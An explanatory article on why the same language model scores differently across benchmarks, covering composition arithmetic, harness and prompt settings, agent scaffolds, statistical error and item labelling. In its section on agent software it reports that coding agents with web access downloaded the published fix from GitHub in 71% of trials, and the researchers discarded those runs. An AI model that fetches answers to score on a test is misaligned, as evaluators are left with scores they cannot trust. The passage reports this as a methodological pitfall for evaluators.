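# Why the same AI model scores differently on different benchmarks, and how to measure what the benchmarks contain

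## What a benchmark score is an average of

A benchmark is a set of test items, each a question or task, with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies and researchers run large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on benchmarks to find out what the models can do and which does it best. They usually report a single score, the percentage of items the model got right, and leaderboards rank models by it. This causes little trouble with a single benchmark, but the same model often scores differently on two benchmarks, even when their names suggest that they test the same thing.

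*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in July 2024, on two datasets that researchers often group as "knowledge QA". The model answered 77.1% of the items correctly on CommonsenseQA and 17.9% on Natural Questions Open (NQ-Open), a gap of about 59 points. Both runs used the same harness, which is the software that sends items to a model, extracts its answers and scores them.

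### Two tests of knowledge

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset built from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Crowd workers wrote 12,247 questions, each with five answer options. One question is "Where would I not want a fox?", and the answer is "hen house". Two other workers then tried each question, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least one got it right, so the questions lean towards what people find easy. People score 88.9% on the dataset.

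*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) built NQ-Open from real Google queries, typed by people who did not already know the answer. A typical item is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", with the reference answer "Zone Improvement Plan". The model gets no answer options and has to write an answer that exactly matches a reference answer, apart from small clean-ups such as lowercasing.

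The two tests therefore differ in at least format, content and difficulty. Part of the effect of format is easy to estimate. A model that knows nothing gets 20% on average by guessing among five options and about 0% in free text. If Llama either knows an answer or guesses blindly, its 77.1% on CommonsenseQA means it knows (77.1 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 71%, of the answers. That still leaves a gap of more than 53 points between the tests. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the easier format does not account for the gap. They attribute the rest to a different mix of abilities, which they estimated by switching off parts of the network.

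That conclusion may be right, but a benchmark's format affects scoring as well as guessing. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) had people check answers to 301 NQ-Open questions from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model prompted without worked examples. Exact match marked 12.6% of the answers correct, while the human judges marked 71.4% of the same answers correct. Much of the difference came from answers that were right in substance but worded differently from the reference. For example, a full sentence containing the correct year fails if the reference is only the year. The scoring rule alone therefore made a gap of almost 59 points, about as large as the one between CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open. Llama's 17.9% would not necessarily rise to 70% under a human judge, since the models and prompts differ, but it can't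 be read as the share of these answers that Llama knows.

Content and difficulty also affect scores, even when the format is the same. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) tested the same Llama model with a more tolerant scorer, which accepts an answer if a second model rates its agreement with the reference above a threshold. Llama got 69% on TriviaQA and 40% on WebQuestions. Both are sets of short factual questions, and the model answered both in free text without any documents to consult. One plausible reason for the 29-point gap is where the questions came from. Lee and colleagues point out that TriviaQA's writers already knew the answers and tended to leave hints in the questions, whereas WebQuestions consists of questions people were trying to look up.

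### The score as a weighted average

To determine how much a benchmark's content affects its scores, we need to describe that content. A benchmark's composition is the share of its items in each category of a chosen feature, such as subject, format or difficulty. For example, CommonsenseQA's questions were each written from a ConceptNet relation. Grouped by relation, 47.3% of them are location questions, 17.3% are causes questions, and the rest are divided among the other relations in a list of 22.

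Coverage and overlap are easy to confuse with composition. Coverage is the share of a stated target range of subjects, skills or difficulty levels that a benchmark has enough items to test. A benchmark with three chemistry questions has chemistry in its composition but hardly covers it. Overlap is the extent to which two benchmarks share items or content, or give the same information about models.

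Composition enters the score through simple arithmetic. Sort the items into categories 1 to k, so that each item falls into exactly one. Let w be a category's share of the items and a the model's accuracy on the items in it. Then

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

This formula is an identity, so it requires no assumptions about the model. The number of right answers in a category is its number of items times the accuracy there. Adding these up and dividing by the total number of items gives the overall score. The only condition is that each item counts once, but an item can fit several categories. When Talmor and colleagues labelled 100 of their questions by the kind of common sense required, the average question needed 1.75 kinds. Shares computed from such labels add up to more than 100%, so one has to choose a main label for each item or split the item between categories before the formula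 applies.

Whoever collected the benchmark's items set the w's, deliberately or not. The a's depend on both the model and which items represent each category.

In an imaginary example, benchmark A is 70% science and 30% humanities, and benchmark B is 25% science and 75% humanities. On either benchmark, model X answers 60% of science items and 80% of humanities items correctly, while model Y answers 70% and 72%.

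| | Science accuracy | Humanities accuracy | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 80 | 66.0 | 75.0 |
| Model Y | 70 | 72 | 70.6 | 71.5 |

X's score on A is 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 80 = 66, and the other three scores are calculated the same way. Y wins on A by 4.6 points and X wins on B by 3.5, even though each model's accuracy in each subject is the same on both benchmarks. The models tie when science makes up four ninths of the items, about 44%, and Y leads when the share is higher. Anyone who publishes a ranking of X and Y is therefore choosing how much weight to give science, probably without knowing it.

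Real models behave like this, on a smaller scale. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) pools items from dozens of benchmarks and labels each by subject. Among 15 open models, 29.5% of pairs change order between the science items and the art and sports items. The paper also draws test sets of 1,000 items from the pool using four recipes, two of which copy the subject mix of existing benchmarks. The choice of recipe moved a model's score by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. Shifts of this size can reorder models with similar scores, but they are much smaller than the 59-point gap between CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open, so a difference in subject mix like those between the recipes is unlikely to explain most of that gap.

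*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), which tests methods that fetch stored instructions for AI agents, shows the crossing point in real data. One type of query makes up 774 of its 1,235 queries. With the same predictions, one method leads when that type has a weight of zero, and another leads when the weight is one half or more.

The same arithmetic applies when the things averaged are whole benchmarks or components of a task. *BenchScope* (2026) took a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks and replaced the equal weights with random ones. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models reached first place at least once. With weights kept close to equal, the top model still changed in 12% of draws. *StoreBench* (2026), which scores AI agents on running an online shop, combines business results, reliability and continuity, and its ranking is more stable. Shifting weight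 from business results to reliability swaps Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in the middle of the table but does not move the top four.

### Score gaps and rank changes

People who ask why two benchmarks disagree may be asking why a single model's score differs between them, or why the order of several models differs. A model's rank can change even when its score barely does. Model Y scores 70.6 on A and 71.5 on B, but it drops from first to second because X scores below it on A and above it on B.

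The opposite case is a test that is simply harder. If every model loses 15 points on it, each has a large gap between its two scores, but the ranking doesn't change. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this by putting the same news questions to six chatbots with and without answer options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70% and 71%, depending on which AI judge graded the free answers, and the order of the six stayed the same under all three judges. Losses ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the weaker chatbots tended to lose more, so the harder format mostly widened the differences between their scores.

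A change of format doesn't always preserve the ranking. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) made multiple-choice tests harder by pooling the options of several questions, so that a model has more plausible wrong answers to reject. On a reading test called QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points in the ordinary format. In the harder format it lost about 20 points while Gemma lost about 15, so it fell behind. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also found changes in rank after a move from multiple choice to free answers. Whether the ranking changes depends on how unequal the models' losses are and how far apart the models were to begin with. Most of the six news chatbots were far enough apart to keep their order, but neighbours on a crowded leaderboard usually aren't.

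Composition alone can reverse the ranking of two models only if each is better at something. If X had beaten Y in both subjects, X would have had the higher average whatever the share of each subject. Overall rankings don't show which pairs of models could be reversed this way. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined a leaderboard on which none of eight Claude models made the overall top 20, and found three of them in the top five for one category of prompts.

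Both puzzles appear in the pair of knowledge tests. Kim and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Alibaba, which got 82.7% on CommonsenseQA and 4.7% on NQ-Open. Qwen leads Llama by 5.6 points on the first and trails by 13.2 on the second. This reversal can't be explained by NQ-Open being harder for every model. Qwen may know fewer of the facts that people look up on Google, or it may put correct answers in full sentences, which exact match marks as wrong. Something like the latter happened in Kamalloo and colleagues' experiment, where InstructGPT, this time prompted with worked examples, ranked eleventh of twelve systems by exact match and first by human judgment. Qwen's two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

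### Four sources of a gap

Two scores can differ because of how the tests were run, the mix of categories in each benchmark, differences within those categories, or chance. It makes sense to check these causes in roughly that order.

How the test was run comes first because its effect on scores can look like the effect of any other factor. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions, first with answer options and then without them. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Someone who saw only the two averages and thought they came from different benchmarks might well have concluded that the second covered harder medicine.

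Once the runs are comparable, the next possible cause of a score difference is the mix of questions in each benchmark. The news chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested got 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and about 89% to 91% on those from five other services. The gap is partly due to topic, because the Hindi service carries more local, transport and education stories, on which the chatbots do worse in every region. Comparing scores on the same topics narrows the gap, but Hindi still trails, for example on education stories.

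The remaining difference is within categories, where a model's accuracy differs on items with the same label. Such differences are common and can be large. MedQA and MedBullets both consist of four-option questions about a patient's case, yet all fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal ran on them did worse on MedBullets, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. The label "clinical case, four options" evidently leaves out something that affects accuracy, most likely difficulty. A finer label could turn part of this difference into a difference in composition, so the division between the two kinds of difference always depends on the chosen labels.

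Chance affects every accuracy score because each is based on a finite number of questions, and its effect grows as the questions are divided into finer categories. Llama 3.1 8B's 67.5% on MedQA, which has 1,273 questions, has a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either way. For a category of 30 questions with an accuracy near 50%, the interval is about 18 points either way. Chance can also affect changes in rank between benchmarks. On MedQA, the same Llama model trails DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model from 2026, by 27 points. On PubMedQA, where the model judges whether a study's abstract supports a yes, no or maybe, Llama leads 77.8% to 76.0%, a difference of nine questions out of 500.

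## Checking that the tests were run the same way

LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has two published scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. It scored 63.7% with the HELM harness and 48.8% with lm-evaluation-harness. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and attributes the difference to the harnesses.

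Both scores come from the same benchmark, so its content can't explain any of the 15-point gap. If they came from different benchmarks, a reader could easily mistake the gap for a difference in content, so the test procedure has to be checked first.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. It describes a score as the result of several steps: selecting the items, putting a prompt around each, generating a response, extracting and grading an answer, and combining the grades. Every step after the first can change the score even when the items stay the same.

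### Prompts, answers and grading

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that four popular software libraries each used a different prompt for it. Their default temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words, were 0, 0.5 or 1. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could produce with so few questions.

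The prompt matters much more when it leads a model to answer in the wrong format. CyberMetric's prompt contains a placeholder showing where the answer letter should go, and Google's Gemma-4 copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. The model scored 4.0%, while the median for comparable models was 91.9%. After Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder and reran the model, it scored 95.2%.

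Worked examples in the prompt can also change the score. On a task that asks for the techniques used in a cyberattack, the same team compared prompts with no examples, with four examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The median difference between a model's best and worst scores was 7 points, and the largest was 40.

Next, the harness has to extract the answer from the response. RedSage-Bench comes with several extraction rules, none of them marked as official. Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, scores 0.3% if the whole response must match the reference and 80.0% if only the beginning must match. Both scores come from the same stored responses, in which the model often gave the right letter and then kept writing. GPT-5.4 scores between 90.2% and 90.7% under every rule, so the choice of rule also changes the gap between the two models.

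Harnesses also differ in how they score responses they can't read. On one CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's released code leaves unreadable responses out of the total, which gives a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

A harness can score the same multiple-choice question in two ways. It can let the model write its answer, or it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 leads Gemma-4 by 40 points with written answers (85.9% to 45.7%) but trails it by 27 points with probabilities (59.2% to 86.6%).

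### Temperature, length limits and attempts

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how temperature affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an AI agent to fix. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps. With one simple set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both temperatures tested, 0.2 and 0. Because the effect depends on the model, there is no standard correction for temperature.

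Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make runs identical, since small numerical differences in the serving software still make the model produce different outputs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, including at temperature 0.

A limit on response length can reduce a score to nearly zero. SecEval allows five tokens (word fragments) per answer, but the service Berriche and colleagues used to access GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16. The service therefore rejected every request, and the harness searched the error messages for answer letters and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A score near zero from a strong model is a good reason to read its raw responses before doing any statistics.

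The number of attempts also affects the score, and "percentage solved" may not show how many were allowed. With a more elaborate set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average first attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Each number is reasonable to report, but a first-attempt score on one benchmark can't be compared with a best-of-five score on another.

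### Agent software and computing limits

The software that gives an agent its instructions and tools is often called a scaffold or a harness. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, reports that Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points after a switch to the scaffold made by its developer, xAI.

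Some of these differences may be noise, since most comparisons of scaffolds rest on single runs. To check this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference between scaffolds of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

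Some pairs of model and scaffold did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, partly because it doesn't continue responses that hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than one of them, though only on the 45 hard tasks. These results make Epoch's maximum figures believable, but they also mean you can't correct a score by subtracting a standard "scaffold effect".

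Across a wider set of tasks, the model usually affects the score more than the scaffold does. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two scaffolds. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds.

Internet access is worth checking separately, because a score from a run with web access may partly measure how well an agent can find the published solution. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

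Time and memory limits are easier to overlook. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processing power, and the loosest had no cap. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

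Raising the limit seems to have two separate effects. Raising it to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but didn't change the score by more than chance would. Most of the tasks that had hit those errors would have failed anyway. Above that level, the test became easier because the agent could use approaches that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages, and the score rose faster than the errors fell. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points.

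### Providers and versions

Many companies rent out access to the same open models, and Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA-Diamond depended on the provider for every model it tried. Some providers returned empty or shortened responses. One provider didn't receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Scores can also depend on how a harness connects to a provider. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one.

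Even a rerun with the same harness and recipe can use different test items. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the official and new runs each had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but none of the items were the same. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the source table in a different order before HELM drew its sample. It is therefore safer to match two sets of results by the text of the items than by their numbers.

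On a reasoning benchmark in the same experiment, the official responses from the model Pythia were all empty. The outside provider's responses began with a new line, which HELM treated as a stop signal, so it deleted the entire response. The local run produced real responses and a low but non-zero score.

A product name may not identify a model either. DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, and the number of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks solved in OpenCode rose from 19 to 27. In Claude Code the number hardly changed: the old model solved 21 and 23 in two runs, and the new one solved 24 and 23. If a record listed only "DeepSeek Flash", a reader couldn't tell why the OpenCode scores differed.

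### Two pairs of tasks with the same purpose

Berriche and colleagues' audit shows how these choices combine when two benchmarks are meant to test the same thing. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and name the group behind an attack. The team compared how the two benchmarks ranked ten models using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed. Tau-b was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Ten models make 45 pairs, so without ties a value of 0.29 means that 29 pairs are in the same order in both rankings and 16 are reversed.

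The team attributes the gap mostly to the scoring rules. In the attribution task, CTI-Bench's more lenient rule gives credit for naming a related group, while AthenaBench accepts only the right one. Llama-3.3 scores 70% on CTI-Bench and 0% on AthenaBench. The lenient rule accounts for 26 points of that 70-point gap, since the model scores 44% under CTI-Bench's strict rule. When the team ran both tasks with the same procedure, the scores were 38% and 18%.

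That leaves 20 of the 70 points to be explained by the questions themselves or by chance. Chance is a plausible explanation because CTI-Bench's version has only 50 questions, so the 38% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. With only ten models, neither rank correlation (0.29 or 0.24) is clearly different from zero.

When the audit used a common procedure, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark, and Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight. The new rankings may not be right, since the team also had to make debatable choices, such as using an AI model to extract and judge answers. But rankings that change this much with the test procedure can't support conclusions about what the questions contain.

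### How much of the gap is chance

Suppose a model gets 80% on a benchmark of 200 items and 75% on another of 1,000, and both tests were run in the same way. The 5-point gap could still be luck. If each item is simply right or wrong and the items are independent, the standard error of a score p on n items, which is the typical size of its random error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it next to every score. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% interval. For a gap between two benchmarks with different items, the squared errors add up:

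SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

| | Score | Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 80% | 200 | 2.8 points | 74.5 to 85.5 |
| Second benchmark | 75% | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 72.3 to 77.7 |
| Gap | 5 points | | 3.1 points | −1.2 to 11.2 |

The interval for the gap includes zero, so these results don't show that the model does better on the first kind of question. Adding any number of items to the second benchmark wouldn't change this, because the first score's error is too large by itself. If both percentages stayed the same, the first benchmark would need about 350 items for the interval to exclude zero.

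Comparing two models on one benchmark requires a different formula. Both models answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong, so part of the luck cancels out. Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and calculates the standard error of the average difference. This is usually smaller than the standard error from a formula that assumes the models answered separate sets of items.

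Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the simple interval is too narrow for small benchmarks. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the interval has zero width. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For a score of 80% on 200 items, it runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, which is close to the simple interval.

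All of these intervals treat the items as a sample from a larger supply of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on that larger supply from accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of items. If the goal is only to explain why the model did better on these 200 items than on those 1,000, the choice of items is not a source of error. The remaining error comes from the model's inconsistency between attempts, which repeated runs can measure. For claims about a subject or skill, the right intervals are the wider ones that account for the sampling of items.

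Items often aren't independent, and then the simple formula gives too small an error. This happens when several questions refer to one passage, when a benchmark translates the same question into several languages, or when someone counts repeated attempts at one item as separate items. Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of items in the same group:

SE² (grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same group

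Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. If the model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In the example above, if the 200 items were five questions on each of 40 passages, and the model always got all five right or all five wrong, there would effectively be 40 items, and the first score's standard error would be 6.3 points instead of 2.8.

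Grading by an AI model adds another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026) estimates that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, because they left out variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding more items doesn't help with disagreement between graders. Using the same grader for both benchmarks removes one difference between them, but that grader may still be stricter with one kind of question.

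### The minimum record

Berriche and colleagues propose an "evaluation pipeline card" that records how each task was run and scored. The table below combines its main fields with the details of providers and computing limits that mattered in Epoch's and Anthropic's tests. Prompts for different benchmarks can't be identical, but they can follow the same policy on worked examples, reasoning and answer format.

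| What to record for each score | What to do about a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date, provider, reasoning setting | Run again |
| Benchmark version and the items actually scored | Recompute on the right items, or run any that are missing |
| Full prompt, including worked examples | Run again |
| Temperature, length limit, stop signals, number of attempts | Run again, unless stored attempts allow a recalculation |
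| For agents: scaffold version, tools, web access, time, processor and memory limits | Run again |
| Extraction rule or AI grader, partial credit, treatment of unreadable answers | Grade the stored responses again |
| Score and response for each item | Ask the evaluator for them, or run again |

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate whether old scores are still valid after an update. A change in the first number means the tests must be rerun, a change in the second means the old runs only need regrading, and a change in the third means the old scores remain valid.

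Most published scores lack such a record. In the collection of results that Batzner and colleagues assembled, 98% of entries omit the provider or platform that ran the model. On average across the collection's 31 reporting formats, only 23% of entries include the temperature.

If the responses are available, the easiest remedy is to count the empty and unreadable ones, then grade both benchmarks' responses by the same rules. This won't correct for a bad prompt or for responses that were cut off too early. On five of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, changing the prompt and generation settings altered the models' ranking more than changing how answers were extracted.

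The next option is to rerun a random subset of each benchmark with one harness and compare the result with the published score. Suppose the published score is 75% on 1,000 items and the rerun covers 200 of them. The two scores could differ by 5 to 7 points by chance alone, depending on how consistent the model is. A rerun of this size would detect a problem as large as LLaMA's, but not a difference of 2 points. The test is more precise if results for each item are published, because the two runs can be compared on the same 200 items. If 5% of the answers change between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference is at most √(0.05/200), or 1.6 points.

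Shi and colleagues used a similar check when they moved benchmarks into their own software. They ran the same agent and model several times on both the original and converted versions. Matching average scores don't guarantee that every item works, so it is worth reading some of the failures even when the scores agree. In one of their converted benchmarks, all four tasks that reached human reviewers depended on events that the software never triggered, so every agent failed them.

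Sometimes a rerun is impossible, for instance because the provider has withdrawn the model. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points between coding agents until the settings are documented and matched. Larger gaps can also come from the test procedure, since LLaMA's scores differed by 15 points on identical questions. Without stored responses or a rerun, there is no sound way to work out how much of such a gap comes from the procedure and how much from the data.

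## Labelling and comparing what datasets contain

A benchmark's title is a poor guide to its contents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which sorts benchmarks into 18 categories, had to correct some entries because their titles were misleading or ambiguous. For example, CyBench was listed only under software engineering, although it tests cybersecurity. Even a correct label for a whole benchmark doesn't show its composition, so you have to label the individual items to measure it.

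The procedure has six steps: choose the features that might affect scores, define the categories, label the items with a classifier, check a sample by hand, compute the shares, and compare them between datasets. *BenchHub* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) did all of this on a large scale. Its collection began with 38 benchmarks and 303,000 items in English and Korean. The experiments in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* use the current version, which has 54 benchmarks and 839,000 items in ten languages.

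### Choosing features and categories

BenchHub uses six features. Three describe a whole dataset and three describe single items.

| Feature | Unit | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Dataset | The stated purpose, such as mathematical reasoning or code generation |
| Answer format | Dataset | Two options, multiple choice, short answer, long answer, open-ended, comparison of two responses |
| Tool use | Dataset | What the benchmark grades, such as the call to a tool or the final answer |
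| Subject | Item | 6 broad and 64 narrow subjects, with several allowed per item |
| Skill | Item | Knowledge, reasoning, value judgement |
| Cultural setting | Item | General, or specific to a place or culture |

Labelling a whole dataset at once takes little work, because the documentation usually supplies the labels, but it only works if the dataset is uniform. In one of BenchHub's early experiments, the multiple-choice items had anywhere from 3 to 18 options. Blind guessing gets 33% on items with 3 options and less than 6% on items with 18, so recording the number of options for each item is also worthwhile.

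The categories can come from several sources. BenchHub adapted its subjects from the Dewey Decimal library system and Korean classification systems. *RepBench* (2026) derived 182 categories from the stated aims of 13,427 benchmark papers. Because that list is based on what researchers say they measure, it omits subjects that nobody set out to test. Studies of AI at work often start from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve.

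Narrow categories are more informative but harder to apply. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) found O\*NET's two finer levels of work activity too detailed for consistent labelling. It instead sorted 12,611 descriptions of work tasks into 108 clusters, and the clusters into 18 categories. Researchers can label with the 18 categories and use the clusters when they need more detail. A reasonable test of any list of categories is whether two people who read only the definitions usually choose the same category for an item.

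Definitions also have to specify what the label describes. BenchHub's instructions are to label each question by the knowledge needed to answer it, whatever topic it mentions, so a problem about counting apples belongs under mathematics and not food. Without such a rule, a set of arithmetic problems could be mislabelled as a test of cooking and shopping.

Like single items, whole datasets often fit more than one category, and *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) expects most benchmarks to carry several labels. Each category's share depends on the rule for counting those labels. Suppose 60 of 100 items are about law only, and the other 40 are mainly about law but also about legal history. Legal history has a share of 40% if every label counts, 20% if each item is split equally between its labels, and zero if each item keeps only its main label. The shares in two datasets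 are comparable only if both are counted by the same rule.

### Labelling the items and checking the labels

BenchHub adds a dataset in four stages. Software, with help from a language model, first converts the files to a common layout. A model then identifies the task and answer format from the documentation and a few sample items. Next, a classifier labels every item by subject, skill and cultural setting, and BenchHub adds the labelled items to its collection. People check and correct the automatic output of the first two stages, which agreed with human annotators in 100% and 96.4% of cases respectively.

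The classifier is a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with extra training. Hand-labelled examples of every category were hard to get, so the team had GPT-4o describe imaginary questions for each combination of labels and trained the classifier to recover the labels from the descriptions. On 307 items from seven benchmarks that already had similar labels, the classifier's accuracy was 0.871 for subject, 0.967 for skill and 0.986 for cultural setting.

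The figure for subject somewhat overstates the classifier's accuracy, because an answer counted as correct if the original label was among those assigned, even if others were superfluous. In a stricter check, an annotator reviewed more than 200 items to which the classifier had given at least two subjects, and noted both wrong and missing labels. The F1 score, which penalises both kinds of error, was 0.835 for the broad subjects and 0.754 for the narrow ones. The figure for cultural setting is high partly because the classifier only had to choose between "general" and "local". The team had reduced the choice to these two because the classifier was less reliable at naming the country.

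Labelling each item with more than one model can help catch errors. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) used two models to independently label items from 16 benchmarks. Labels the models agreed on needed only a light check, and people settled the rest. In BenchHub, a majority vote among three classifiers raised agreement with human labels by 2.4 points, at three times the cost. Neither method catches a mistake that all the models make, so the sample you check by hand should include items on which they agree.

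To estimate a classifier's error rate of about 10% to within 4 percentage points, you need to check roughly 215 items. When comparing two benchmarks, it is best to check that many in each, since the classifier may do worse on one of them.

Which items you label also matters. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) labelled six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It counted 115,700 questions in MMLU, while BenchHub has 14,042. The larger number equals MMLU's test questions plus its training, development and validation questions. Only the test questions, about 12% of that total, contribute to a model's score, so the composition of the other 88% can't explain it.

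### What BenchHub's audit found

The audit found large differences in subject mix among benchmarks that people treat as general tests. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the prompts in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses to their own questions. They make up more than half of MMLU and of MixEval, which combines existing benchmark questions to resemble real users' queries.

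The mix of subjects also varies between language versions. Korean MMLU, which uses original Korean questions rather than translations, is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). If a model scores lower on it than on the English test, the model may be weaker in Korean, weaker in engineering or both.

Even "STEM" may be too coarse a label here. In BenchHub's revised analysis, science's share of Korean MMLU is within about one point of the share for humanities and social science. If the two counts are comparable, technology must make up more than half of the benchmark. Someone who matched it by STEM share to an English set of physics and biology questions would still be comparing tests of different subjects.

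The audit also reports that 65.1% of the English items fall outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. This figure depends heavily on how those subjects are defined. If the classifier labels CommonsenseQA's question about where a fox would be unwelcome as "biology", the question falls outside a scope of only "common sense" but within one that includes everyday knowledge of animals. ToolBench is advertised as a test of whether models call the right software tools, which describes an activity and hardly any subject. For items with several labels, the figure also depends on whether one matching label is enough.

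Kim, Yoo and colleagues tested how much labelling errors affect the share. Changing 5% of the labels at random raised it from 65.1% to 66.1%, and adding errors modelled on the classifier's own mistakes raised it to 65.7%. Even with 30% of the labels changed, they report a share of about 69%. Since errors raise the share, its true value may be slightly lower than 65.1%. These tests cover only the items' labels, and a different definition of the advertised subjects could change the share much more.

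Large datasets may also dominate the 65.1% figure. ToolBench and BBQ, a test of social bias, supply about 136,000 of BenchHub's 251,000 English items, or 54%. If the figure weights every item equally, anywhere from 24% to 100% of the items in the other English benchmarks could fall outside the advertised subjects. So the audit is good evidence that titles leave out a lot of content, but it doesn't show that two thirds of a typical benchmark is off topic. Shares for each benchmark are more useful than a pooled figure.

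### Measuring the distance between two compositions

With many categories, it is convenient to express the difference between two sets of shares as one number. The simplest is total variation distance. If p and q are the shares of each category in the two benchmarks, then

TV = ½ × the sum of |p − q| over all categories

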